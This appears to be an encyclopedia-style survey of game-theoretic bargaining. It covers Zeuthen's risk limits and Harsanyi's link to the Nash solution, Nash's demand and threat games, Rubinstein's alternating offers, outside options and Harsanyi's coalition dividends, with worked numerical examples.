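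In the abstract of *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (1964), the economist Robert Bishop reports that Harsanyi reviewed both theories and found Hicks's distinctly inferior to Zeuthen's, a verdict Bishop calls understandable. Zeuthen's bargainers compare two offers, and a rule determines who moves next, whereas Hicks attached a length of strike to each wage separately and gave no such rule. Bishop also complained that Hicks assumed, without giving a reason, that the union may be ignorant of the employer's position but the employer always knows the union's.

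### From risk limits to the Nash product

Zeuthen did his calculations in money. Harsanyi redid them in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility, a step Zeuthen had mentioned as possible. The money version is the special case in which every extra unit of money is worth the same to a given party.

The change to utility makes the comparison between the parties legitimate. A risk limit is a ratio of differences in one party's utility, so it does not depend on how that utility is scaled, and one can compare A's limit with B's without a common unit of satisfaction. Zeuthen's rule therefore meets the scale invariance condition that Nash later imposed on his solution.

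The proof of equivalence takes a few lines. Set both disagreement utilities to zero, and write

- a₁ and b₁ for the utilities of A and B under A's proposal,
- a₂ and b₂ for their utilities under B's proposal.

A's risk limit is (a₁ − a₂)/a₁, which equals 1 − a₂/a₁. B's is (b₂ − b₁)/b₂, or 1 − b₁/b₂. A has the lower limit when

a₂/a₁ > b₁/b₂,

and multiplying both sides by a₁b₂ turns this into

a₂b₂ > a₁b₁.

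The left side is the Nash product of B's proposal and the right side is the Nash product of A's. So the party with the lower risk limit is always the one whose proposal has the lower Nash product.

To pass the turn to the other side, that party must make a proposal with a higher product than the one it faces. The other side must then beat the new product, and so on. If the feasible set is convex, the product rises to a single peak along the frontier and then falls. A and B start on opposite sides of the peak, and each moves towards it. Harsanyi argued that they reach it in a finite number of steps, since money has a smallest unit and people ignore differences too small to matter to them.

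A party that proposes the Nash solution never has to concede, because every other proposal has a lower Nash product and so gives the other side the lower risk limit. The same algebra gives some support to Nash's independence axiom. Who concedes depends on the two proposals and the disagreement point, and removing an agreement that nobody has proposed changes none of these.

The climb can fail if the parties cannot use lotteries, because the frontier may then bend inward. Sapsford reports several such cases from the economist Alan Coddington. If the frontier follows a curve along which the product is constant, the two risk limits are equal for every pair of proposals, and the theory does not determine an outcome. If it bends inward more sharply, concessions lower the product. If it has several peaks, the parties can get stuck at a lower one. Lotteries remove all these cases. Zeuthen's theory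 then predicts that a strike never happens when some agreement would benefit both sides, so it explains strikes no better than the first version of Hicks's theory.

### A and B make concessions

In the division of one unit of money, suppose A asks for 0.9 and B offers A 0.5. A's utilities from the two proposals are 0.9 and 0.5. B's are the square roots of 0.1 and 0.5, or 0.316 and 0.707. The risk limits are

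- for A, (0.9 − 0.5)/0.9 = 0.44,
- for B, (0.707 − 0.316)/0.707 = 0.55.

A can bear less risk, so A concedes. Comparing the products of the two parties' utilities gives the same result, because A's proposal has a product of 0.9 × 0.316 = 0.285, and B's has a larger one of 0.5 × 0.707 = 0.354.

A must now make a proposal whose product is above 0.354, so it must ask for less than 0.809. If A asks for 0.8, the turn passes to B, who must offer more than 0.512. The table shows seven rounds, with each side changing its proposal by round amounts.

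| A asks for | B offers A | A's risk limit | B's risk limit | Product of A's proposal | Product of B's proposal | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.444 | 0.553 | 0.285 | 0.354 | A |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.354 | B |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.358 | 0.369 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.267 | 0.255 | 0.375 | 0.369 | B |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.209 | 0.375 | 0.379 | A |
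| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.143 | 0.134 | 0.383 | 0.379 | B |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.383 | 0.385 | A |

The two proposals converge on A's Nash share of two thirds, where the product is 0.3849. B's caution about risk reduces its share, as it does under Nash's formula. If B had linear utility like A's, its risk limit in the first round would be (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8 instead of 0.55, and the concessions would end at an even split.

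The theory does not specify the size of each concession, but the process reaches the Nash solution only if neither side concedes past it. Small concessions do no harm. If A had moved only from 0.9 to 0.85, its limit would still have been lower than B's, and A would have had to concede again. But if A had dropped straight to 0.6, B would have had to concede only until it reached 0.6, and A would have ended up with about 0.07 less than under the Nash solution. The result also depends on how finely the money can be divided. If A and B can divide it only in tenths, they settle on 0.7, which has the highest product of the available divisions.

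### Why should the lower risk limit concede?

Expected utility alone does not justify Zeuthen's rule. In the first round, A should hold out if it thinks the chance that B will refuse is below 0.44, and B should hold out if it thinks the chance that A will refuse is below 0.55. Neither condition depends on how the two limits compare. If each thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the other will refuse, both should hold out, and the talks may collapse.

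Harsanyi tried to derive the rule from more general postulates, five of them by Sapsford's count. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, picks out utility maximisation, symmetry and monotonicity. Under utility maximisation, each party weighs the chance of a refusal against its own risk limit. Symmetry means that both parties follow the same rule of behaviour. Monotonicity means, roughly, that a party is more likely to refuse the more it would lose by accepting, relative to what it would lose in a conflict.

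In outline, the argument starts from the case where the two limits are equal, so that A and B are in the same position and equally likely to refuse. If B's limit rises, B becomes more likely to refuse, and A faces a greater risk by holding out. A knows B's utilities and can work this out, so A has more reason to give way and B has less.

Endriss questions Harsanyi's assumption that if A accepts B's proposal, A gets exactly that proposal. B might accept A's proposal at the same moment, and then it would be fair to toss a coin between the two. This possibility makes accepting more attractive than Harsanyi allowed. In the first round, it would lower A's tolerable risk from 0.44 to 0.29 and B's from 0.55 to 0.38. A's is still lower, and Endriss finds that the correction never changes who concedes.

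Other critics rejected the postulates themselves. Bishop and the economist John Cross disputed Harsanyi's derivation, and Schelling objected to building symmetry into a theory of bargaining at all. Harsanyi's derivation depends heavily on symmetry, as Nash's does. Without it, B's higher limit would not show that B is more likely to stand firm, because A might be more obstinate. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, hold that Zeuthen's process needs an outside arbiter to make the parties follow it. Endriss notes that near the end, when the limits are equal and both sides are supposed to concede, one of them can gain by standing still and letting the other concede alone. AI researchers had to deal with this problem when they turned Zeuthen's rule into a protocol for software agents.

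The gamble is also odd because each party assumes at every round that the other will either give in completely or break off the talks, even though it keeps seeing the other make partial concessions. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, wrote that such bargainers "almost perversely ignore" earlier offers. He concluded that the theory fits either people who cannot learn from experience or a negotiation with a single round. In his own model, each side has a wage that maximises its expected gain from refusing to concede, and the settlement can fall anywhere between those two wages. This restores a range of outcomes, though a smaller one than Edgeworth's.

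### Where do the probabilities come from?

A risk limit is the largest risk a party would accept. To decide whether to hold out, the party must also estimate the actual risk, and Sapsford points out that neither Zeuthen nor Harsanyi explained how it does so.

The Dutch economist Jan Pen tried to fill this gap in the 1950s. In his theory, the union's estimate of the risk depends on how much the employer would lose from a conflict at the wage under discussion, since an employer with a lot to lose is unlikely to let the talks fail. The union settles when its estimate reaches the largest risk it will bear, and the employer does the same. This gives two equations for one unknown, the wage, and in general no wage satisfies both. Pen saw bargaining as the process that shifts the equations until some wage satisfies both. As Sapsford observes, Pen never said what causes these shifts, so the theory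 yields no prediction.

Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, found a deeper difficulty. Each party worries that the other will walk away, but neither considers leaving. If failure is the worst outcome for both, quitting is never worthwhile, and each can work out that the other will not do it. The risk of breakdown, on which the theory depends, then disappears. Dias and Vetschera restore it by supposing that a better outside offer may draw one of the parties away during the talks. The probability of a breakdown then depends on outside conditions, such as how many other buyers are looking for a house, and the parties no longer have to guess at each other's temperament.

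This repair applies only to negotiations in which such offers can appear, so it does not fit well when a union and an employer are tied to each other. Each side must also know the other's utilities to calculate whose limit is lower, and real negotiators have strong reasons to hide theirs. According to *The Homeless Observer*, a history of Harsanyi's thought between 1950 and 1964, he gradually turned from what the social scientist does not know about people to what people do not know about each other, the subject of his later models.

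### Strike lengths in place of risks

Bishop's 1964 theory keeps Zeuthen's pair of offers but replaces the risk of conflict with Hicks's measure, the length of a strike. Each party works out the longest strike it would endure if it were sure to win its whole demand at the end. The party with the shorter limit concedes.

Suppose A and B are negotiating a contract that expires in a year, and a strike would use up part of that year. A can accept B's offer and get 0.5 for the whole year, or get 0.9 for whatever remains after a strike. The two options are worth the same to A if the strike lasts 0.44 of the year, or 5.3 months, and 0.44 is also A's risk limit. B would hold out for up to 0.55 of the year, or 6.6 months, so A concedes, as under Zeuthen's rule.

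The two theories can differ once the parties discount the future. For a contract with no end date, a party with discount rate r would endure a strike of at most

s = (log of own offer − log of other's offer) / r,

where the offers are its utilities per year. If A and B both discount at 10 per cent a year, A would hold out for 5.9 years and B for 8.0, and A still concedes. If A discounts at only 5 per cent, its limit doubles to 11.8 years and B has to concede instead. (The strikes are absurdly long because the winner would enjoy its terms for ever.) Repeating the algebra with these limits shows that the concessions now lead to the agreement that maximises

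u₁^(1/r₁) · u₂^(1/r₂).

This is the weighted Nash solution, with the same weights that Binmore and colleagues derived for impatient parties who take turns making offers. At rates of 5 and 10 per cent, A has a weight of two thirds and so gets 0.8 of the money, compared with 0.67 when the two are equally patient.

Lucien Foldes published a similar idea in the same year. In his theory, which Sapsford also surveys, the parties compare how long they would wait for their own terms, and the less patient one gives way at once, so neither waits. In Bishop's theory too, the sides settle without a strike, and the possible lengths of a strike measure their strength. Bishop's combined theory is clearer than Zeuthen's about what a conflict costs, and it ties the weights to something an observer could in principle measure, but it does not explain the strikes that Hicks had attributed to mistakes.

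### Confidence and perception as sources of the weights

Dias and Vetschera also dropped the assumption that each side hopes to have its own offer accepted in full. Their negotiators expect the talks to end somewhere between the two current offers. A party's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, measures how close to its own offer it expects the outcome to be. Zeuthen's original theory is the case in which both parties have a confidence of 1, which makes their expectations incompatible.

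A less confident party expects less from holding out, so it tolerates less risk. If A and B each have a confidence of one half, their limits in the first round fall to 0.29 and 0.38, and A still concedes. If A's confidence is 0.9 and B's is 0.3, the limits become 0.42 and 0.27, and B concedes. Dias and Vetschera proved that when both utility functions are concave, meaning that neither party likes risk, the process ends at a weighted Nash solution whose weights depend only on the ratio of the two confidences. Two equally confident negotiators therefore reach the ordinary Nash solution, however high or low their confidence, while an A with three times B's confidence would get 0.86 of the money. Dias and Vetschera could make no clear predictions when they simulated parties without concave utilities.

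The result gives "bargaining power" a definite meaning that does not depend on the merits of either side's case. A's confidence raises A's share even when unfounded, because the theory does not require the parties' expectations to be consistent with each other or with what happens. The result also reintroduces something like the bargaining ability that Nash had removed by assuming equally skilled parties.

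Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan derive the weights from perception. They start from Weber's law in psychology, which says that people notice a change in a weight, a sound or a light only if it exceeds a certain fraction of the original level. They apply this to gains in utility. A party keeps raising its claim as long as a further increase would be large enough for it to notice and small enough for the other side to tolerate. If both parties notice the same small percentage, they stop where a small step raises one side's gain and lowers the other's in equal proportion, which is the Nash solution. If A can notice a change of 1 per cent but B needs a change of 2 per cent, A has a weight of two thirds, as in Bishop's example of unequal patience.

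This derivation uses neither an arbiter nor the independence axiom. Its bargainers move in the opposite direction from Zeuthen's, starting with modest claims that both can accept and then bargaining over what is left. The result matches Nash's exactly only in the limit of very fine perception. If A and B both fail to notice changes smaller than 20 per cent, the formulas leave about a twentieth of the money undivided after the first round. After A and B share out the remainder in the same way, A has 0.673 of the unit instead of 0.667.

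## Would self-interested bargainers reach the Nash solution?

Harsanyi proved that Zeuthen's concessions lead to the Nash solution if both sides follow Zeuthen's rule, but a selfish party may have no reason to follow it. His proof lacks a game with definite moves in which the parties reach the Nash solution when each does what is best for itself.

### The Nash program

In a 1951 paper on non-cooperative games, Nash suggested treating each step of a negotiation as a move in a larger game and taking the equilibria of that game as the outcome of the negotiation. Harsanyi quoted the passage in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published. Economists call this approach the Nash program. The difficulty is to find "a suitable, and convincing, non-cooperative model for the negotiation".

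Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, carried out the project for two players. In the abstract of a 1950 version for the RAND Corporation, he announced two derivations of the same solution, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation. He thought each helped to justify the other. He conceded that no game can include every bargaining device, but he wanted the game to let each party use "all the essential strengths of his position".

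Harsanyi recalled that Nash's papers at first led game theorists to develop cooperative and non-cooperative theory separately, and that interest moved to non-cooperative models of bargaining only in the 1970s. Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, judged the program still "full of energy". Binmore and colleagues saw a practical use for it, since economists want a simple formula for the outcome of bargaining and can use explicit games to work out which formula suits which kind of negotiation and what numbers to put into it.

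### The demand game

Nash modeled the negotiation as the demand game, in which A and B secretly name their demands and get them only if the two are compatible. The demands are final, so the game describes negotiators who can commit to a position.

The game has an equilibrium at every exact division of the money, but it also has wasteful ones. If A and B each ask for the whole unit, both get nothing, and neither can do better by changing only its own demand. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, described others in which the players randomize their demands. Suppose both have linear utility, and each asks for 0.3 with probability 3/7 and for 0.7 with probability 4/7. Either demand then brings 0.3 on average, so neither player has a reason to change, and the talks fail about a third of the time.

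To select one equilibrium, Nash blurred the edge of the feasible set. Suppose A and B are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, and let p be the probability they both assign to the demands u₁ and u₂ being compatible. This probability is 1 well inside the feasible set and falls smoothly to 0 just outside it. If disagreement is worth zero to both, A chooses u₁ to maximise u₁p, and B chooses u₂ to maximise u₂p. A stops raising its demand when asking for another 1 per cent would reduce the probability of agreement by 1 per cent, and B does the same. In symbols,

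u₁ · ∂p/∂u₁ = u₂ · ∂p/∂u₂ = −p.

The pair of demands that satisfies this condition has the largest product u₁u₂ of all pairs with the same probability of being compatible. As the uncertainty shrinks, these pairs move closer to the frontier, and the equilibrium demands approach the Nash solution. The result covers only equilibria with some chance of agreement, because there are also equilibria in which both parties demand too much for any agreement to be possible.

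Suppose A and B are dividing a sum of money close to one unit, but don't know the exact amount. Asking for an extra hundredth adds the same risk of exceeding the total whether A or B does it, so in equilibrium it must raise both parties' utilities by the same percentage. The percentages are equal only when A asks for twice as much as B, which is also the division that maximizes the Nash product.

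For example, suppose demands that add up to s always fit if s is at most 0.95 and never fit if s is above 1.05. In between, they fit with probability 1 − ((s − 0.95)/0.1)². A then asks for 0.639 and B for 0.319, with a 0.6 per cent chance that together they have asked for too much. If the uncertain range shrinks to between 0.99 and 1.01, they ask for 0.660 and 0.330. As the range narrows to a point, their demands approach the Nash shares of two thirds and one third.

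### Is the uncertainty a reason or a device?

*Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) quotes an early objection from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who found Nash's argument ingenious and mathematically sound but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Nash introduced the uncertainty to escape the "troublesome non-uniqueness" of the equilibria. It helps his argument that real negotiators are rarely sure exactly how much they can ask for, and that a small doubt of this kind is enough for the result, whatever the exact form of p.

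But p has to fall smoothly. If every amount between 0.95 and 1.05 were equally likely, the risk would begin abruptly at 0.95, and each extra thousandth demanded would lower the chance of agreement by one percentage point. Neither party would take that risk for so small a gain unless its share was already tiny. Any division of 0.95 that gave A at least 0.1 and B at least 0.05 would then be an equilibrium, and most of the indeterminacy would return.

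Duman and Trockel found that the argument also depends on both parties judging the risk in the same way. They changed the uncertainty so that one party's chance of success falls faster than the other's as their demands rise, and proved that every weighted Nash solution is the limit for some version of this change. For example, when a neutral observer would put the chance of compatible demands at 90 per cent, A might act as if it were 92 per cent and B as if it were 85 per cent. If A and B differ in this way at every level of risk, A's weight is about two thirds and A gets about 0.8 of the money. Duman and Trockel concluded that the ordinary Nash solution is no more stable than the weighted ones. The uncertainty explains why the parties maximise a product, but the equal weights come from assuming that both parties see the same risk, much as the equal weights in Nash's first derivation come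 from the symmetry axiom.

A risk of failure also doesn't always lead to the Nash solution. In Rasmusen's model, players choose how tough to be. In his simplest example, each player's share is its toughness divided by the total toughness, and the probability that the talks fail is one twelfth of the total. The player with the larger share has more to lose from a failure, so it has less reason to be tough. Two players with linear utility both choose a toughness of 3, divide the money equally, and fail to agree half the time. If B instead has square-root utility, A gets about 0.59 of the money when the talks succeed. B gets less than half because it is more cautious, but more than it would under the Nash solution.

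Harsanyi returned to the demand game in 1977 with what he called the compressed Zeuthen model, which Binmore and colleagues describe. If the demands are incompatible, the two parties, A and B, each decide whether to accept the other's offer or hold out. This second stage has three equilibria, in which A concedes, B concedes, or both choose at random. Harsanyi used Zeuthen's rule to select the equilibrium in which the proposal with the larger Nash product wins. Both parties foresee this and open with the Nash solution. But self-interest alone does not rule out the other two equilibria, so the model needs Zeuthen's rule as a separate assumption.

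### Threats

The demand game takes the disagreement point as given, but the consequences of failed talks often depend on what the parties do next. If they would go on to play some other game, Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, lists three candidates for the disagreement point:

- the payoffs that the players can guarantee themselves whatever the other does,
- the payoffs of an equilibrium that they would naturally fall back on,
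- the payoffs from threats that they choose in order to improve their bargaining positions.

In Nash's second game of 1953, each party first commits to a threat, which is a strategy it will carry out if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain and reach the Nash solution relative to that point. Because the settlement is always Pareto optimal, a threat that improves it for one party makes it worse for the other. The parties therefore have directly opposed interests when choosing threats, and Nash proved that every equilibrium leads to the same settlement.

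The settlement is easy to calculate if both parties value money linearly and can make payments to each other, a condition economists call transferable utility. Let M be the largest total the parties can earn together, and let d₁ and d₂ be their payoffs if they carry out their threats. The Nash solution gives each party its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus M − d₁ − d₂, which comes to

M/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2 for the first party and M/2 − (d₁ − d₂)/2 for the second.

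Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs affects the result. The first party chooses its threat to make d₁ − d₂ as large as possible, and the second to make it as small as possible. This zero-sum game is called the difference game. Its value, V, is the difference that results when both parties play it well. The parties then receive (M + V)/2 and (M − V)/2, respectively.

Consider two players, Row and Column, whose payoffs without an agreement are as follows, with Row's first.

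| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Row plays bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Row can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin between top and bottom. Column can guarantee 0 by playing left two thirds of the time. With these security levels as the disagreement point, the players would divide the largest possible total, 3, equally and get 1.5 each. But Row ends up 1 ahead of Column by playing top and 1 behind by playing bottom, whatever Column does, so the value of the difference game is 1. Row threatens to play top and gets (3 + 1)/2 = 2, while Column gets 1.

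The threat works even if Column replies by threatening to play right, which would leave the players at −1 and −2. An agreement worth 3 in total would then improve on this by 6, and sharing that gain equally again gives them 2 and 1. The split stays the same because Column can hurt both players but can't change the difference between their payoffs.

Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, proposed the same formula as the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. It splits each pair of payoffs into the players' average payoff and half the difference between their payoffs. The players cooperate to maximize the average. Their competition over the difference is hypothetical and determines how much one should pay the other. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, noted that solutions by Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten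 all give this result when utility is transferable. They also extended the formula to players with private information.

In one of their examples, two hot-dog sellers can each work at an airport or a beach. On a cloudy day, customers want 80 hot dogs at the airport and 30 at the beach. The first seller earns $0.20 on each hot dog and the second earns $2. If both go to the same place, they share its customers equally. They earn the most in total, $166, when the first seller takes the beach and earns $6 and the second takes the airport and earns $160. But the first seller can threaten to go to the airport too, which would leave the first with $8 and the second with $80. This threat sets the value of the difference game at 8 − 80 = −72, so the first seller should receive $47 and the second $119.

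To reach these figures, the second seller pays the first $41 to stay away from the airport, although the first would have earned only $16 with the airport to himself. Most of the payment reflects the damage the first seller could do to the second. That threat may help to predict the deal they make, but it is a doubtful basis for calling the deal fair.

### What makes a threat credible?

The theory assumes that the parties cannot go back on their threats. Suppose Row has threatened to play top, Column has threatened to play right, and the talks fail. Row loses 1 by carrying out the threat and would gain 1 by switching to bottom. If Column expects Row to switch, it has no reason to give in to the threat. Without commitments, top-left and bottom-right are both equilibria of the original game, and Column gets 2 in the second, twice its share under Nash's threat theory. In Harsanyi's account of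 Nash's distinction, players in cooperative games can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements. Courts enforce many contracts, but few would force a party to carry out a threat that hurts both sides.

Reputation may partly substitute for commitment. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) studied players who bargain while playing a repeated game and who can end the talks at any time by signing a binding contract. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. A rational player can pretend to be such a type, and the talks become a contest over who gives in first. Abreu and Pearce showed that as the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, each player can secure almost exactly its payoff from Nash's threat theory. It does so by demanding that payoff in every period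 and carrying out Nash's threat until the other side concedes.

In this setting, the threats are how the players treat each other during the talks, as in a strike or a trade war, so neither has to promise revenge if the talks fail. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found enforcement "much less problematic" in such repeated games than in Nash's original one. Their theory still requires enforceable contracts. Without them, an agreement is only an expectation about future play, and many different expectations can be self-sustaining.

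### Alternating offers

Both of Nash's games from 1953 rely on commitments, which Schelling thought were hard to make in practice. Bargainers in a street market can instead answer one offer with another. Ingolf Ståhl analysed alternating offers before Ariel Rubinstein, whose *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) set no limit on the number of rounds. In Rubinstein's game, A proposes a division and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, one period passes and B makes a proposal, and they continue taking turns until someone accepts. Each period of delay reduces the utility of any agreement, multiplying it by a discount factor δ, a number below 1.

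Nash equilibrium is too permissive for this game because it allows bluffs. Suppose B plans to refuse any share below 0.9. If A believes this, A's best response is to offer 0.9, and a similar equilibrium can produce any other division. But if A offers 0.8 and B expects less from continuing to bargain, B will accept despite its plan. Rubinstein therefore used Selten's stricter concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to remain its best choice after any sequence of offers, including sequences that the plans would never produce.

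In equilibrium, each party offers the other just enough to make refusal pointless. In the division between A and B, let x be A's share when A proposes and y be A's share when B proposes. A must be indifferent between accepting y now and getting x one period later, and B must be indifferent between accepting 1 − x now and getting 1 − y one period later. This gives

y = δx and √(1 − x) = δ√(1 − y).

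Squaring the second equation and substituting the first gives 1 − x = δ²(1 − δx), so

x = (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³).

| Discount factor δ | A's share if A proposes first | A's share if B proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.429 |
| 0.9 | 0.701 | 0.631 |
| 0.99 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Limit as δ approaches 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The parties agree on the first offer. Proposing first is an advantage because the other side would have to wait to make a counteroffer, but the advantage disappears as the wait gets shorter.

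No other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. Binmore and colleagues present a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which we can apply to A and B. Let m be the smallest share that A gets in any such equilibrium when it proposes first, and let M be the largest. If B proposes, A can refuse and get at least m one period later, so B can keep at most 1 − δm. When A proposes, B therefore accepts any share above δ²(1 − δm), and A is sure of getting almost all the rest. So m ≥ 1 − δ²(1 − δm), which rearranges to m ≥ (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³). The same reasoning in the other direction shows that M ≤ (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³). Since M cannot be smaller than m, the two are equal.

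The two parties' proposals have the same Nash product, because moving from A's proposal to B's multiplies A's utility by δ and divides B's by δ. At δ = 0.9, this product is 0.383, close to the maximum of 0.385. As in Zeuthen's process, the proposals lie on opposite sides of the Nash solution, where the product is largest. As δ approaches 1, both proposals converge to that solution.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved the general result for two versions of the game. In one, the parties want to settle because they are impatient. In the other, they don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a risk that some outside event will end the talks for good. If that risk is 10 per cent, the equations for A and B are the same as with a discount factor of 0.9, and A again gets 0.701 when it proposes first. In both versions, the outcome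 approaches the Nash solution as the loss from waiting one more round, or the risk that the talks end, approaches zero.

B's square-root utility has a different meaning in each version. When the talks may break down, it describes B's dislike of gambles, as in Nash's theory. When delay is the only cost, it describes how much extra money B wants for waiting. At δ = 0.9, A wants 11 per cent more money to wait one period and B wants 23 per cent. For short delays, B needs about twice as much compensation as A, and A receives twice as much of the money. An analyst who uses B's measured attitude to risk to predict a negotiation in which only time matters may therefore get the wrong answer.

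### Unequal patience and other costs

If A and B discount the future at different rates, r₁ and r₂, the two proposals no longer have the same Nash product, because a round of delay reduces the less patient party's utility by a larger fraction. Raising A's utility to the power 1/r₁ and B's to the power 1/r₂ corrects for this, since a round of delay then reduces both terms by the same fraction. The two proposals then have the same weighted product, so in the limit they converge to the same weighted Nash solution as in Bishop's theory of strikes. The less patient party receives less because it will accept a worse offer to avoid the next round.

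This result requires the loss from waiting to rise with the amount at stake. Binmore and colleagues also describe a case in which each round costs a party a fixed sum, such as a lawyer's fee. If A proposes first and has the lower fee, A gets the whole amount, however small the difference. If A proposes first but has the higher fee, A gets only a sum equal to B's fee. If the fees are equal, the game has many equilibria, and in some the parties agree only after a delay.

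The outcome also depends on the smallest unit of money. If two equally patient players with linear utility must divide a dollar in whole cents, and their discount factor δ is above 0.99, every division is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A player then loses less than one cent by waiting a round, so can credibly hold out for an extra cent. Binmore and colleagues thought that people usually notice differences in money more finely than differences in the loss from a short delay, so they considered the unique equilibrium the more useful prediction.

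Other procedures can support other solutions. In a game that Hervé Moulin published in 1984, the players bid in an auction for the right to make the first proposal, and the equilibrium outcome is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Binmore and colleagues doubted that such an auction counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense. Alternating offers are a more familiar way to negotiate, so Rubinstein's game supports the Nash solution more strongly than Moulin's supports the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

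### Which disagreement point?

Nash's formula needs a disagreement point, and the result of Binmore and colleagues holds only "with the proper disagreement point chosen". The proper choice depends on what pushes the parties to settle. If they settle to avoid delay, the disagreement point should be what they receive while the talks continue, such as their income during a strike in a wage dispute. If they settle because an outside event may end the talks, it should be what they would receive after that event.

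Both pressures can operate at once. Suppose there is a chance of λ a year that something ends the talks, after which party i gets bᵢ, and suppose the parties receive nothing while they negotiate. The disagreement utility of party i is then

λbᵢ/(λ + rᵢ),

and its weight is proportional to 1/(λ + rᵢ). If λ is 10 per cent and the discount rates are 5 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, A's weight is 0.57, compared with 0.67 when delay is the only pressure. A greater risk of interruption brings the weights closer together, because it threatens both parties equally.

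An outside option is a third kind of alternative, which a party can take only by leaving the talks for good. Economists have often used it as the disagreement point in wage negotiations, but in Rubinstein's game it usually has no effect, because a party that expects more from continuing to bargain than from leaving cannot credibly threaten to leave. If the option is worth more than the share the party would get without it, the party receives exactly the value of the option and the other side keeps the rest.

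The difference can be large. In the wage dispute, suppose each worker brings the employer 80 a day, the employer earns nothing during a conflict, and both sides are equally patient and have linear utility. The workers can earn money elsewhere, in one case by taking temporary jobs during a strike and in the other only by leaving their employer permanently.

| Daily earnings elsewhere | Wage if workers can earn this during a strike | Wage if they must leave permanently |
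|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 65 | 50 |

In the middle column, the outside earnings are the disagreement payoff, so the workers receive those earnings plus half of what remains. In the last column, the workers earn nothing during a strike, so the two sides would split the 80 equally, for a wage of 40. Another job paying 30 or 40 a day doesn't raise that wage. If the other job pays 50, the employer has to match it, but the workers get no share of the surplus above 50.

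This rule depends on when a party can leave. In the version above, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Shaked studied negotiations, such as quick deals by telephone, in which a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, and so can present that offer as final. This threat is credible in some equilibria but not in others, so the game no longer has a single outcome. Binmore and colleagues were also worried that Harsanyi and Selten had reached very different conclusions about outside options, though with a model that was not strictly comparable.

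The value of an outside option may also depend on bargaining. A worker's alternative is often a job with another employer, but they would have to negotiate that wage too, and the employer may have other candidates. Talamàs (2019), in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, modelled a whole market of this kind. As bargaining frictions vanish, the outcome approaches a generalised Nash solution that determines everyone's options together and always gives a unique prediction. The market then has a vertical structure, in which a change can alter the options of those lower down but not of those above.

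## What if there are more than two parties, or preferences are private?

Zeuthen's concessions, Nash's demand game and Rubinstein's alternating offers all lead to the Nash solution when two parties know each other's utilities. With three or more parties, Nash's formula leaves out any deals that some of them could make without the others.

Suppose that parties 1 and 2 can earn 80 together, all three can earn 100, and no other group can earn anything. Each values money in proportion to its amount. The product of the three gains is largest when each party gets 33.3. Parties 1 and 2 together receive 66.7, so they would do better to leave out party 3 and take 40 each. The equal split makes sense only if a deal requires all three to sign, for example because they jointly own a patent.

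### Harsanyi's dividends

Harsanyi published a solution for more than two parties in 1959 and a simpler version in 1963, in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*. According to the biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*, the solution grew out of his doctoral thesis at Stanford. In his model, every group of parties, or coalition, gives its members a dividend, and a party's payoff is the sum of its dividends from all the coalitions it belongs to. The members of each coalition bargain over its dividend as Nash's two parties do, and their disagreement point is what they already have from smaller coalitions.

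| Coalition | Can earn | Already paid out by smaller coalitions | Left to share | Dividend per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single party | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 6.7 |

Parties 1 and 2 each receive 40 + 6.7 = 46.7, and party 3 receives 6.7. Party 3 gets an equal share of the 20 that it adds, but no share of the 80 that the others can earn without it.

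These payoffs are also the Shapley value, which Shapley proposed in 1953 for games with transferable utility. It gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties join one by one, over all possible orders. Party 3 adds 20 if it joins last and nothing otherwise, and it is last in a third of the orders, so its average is 20/3. Dividends produce the Shapley value whenever utility is transferable. If only the whole group can gain, smaller coalitions have no dividends, and the whole group's dividend gives the Nash solution.

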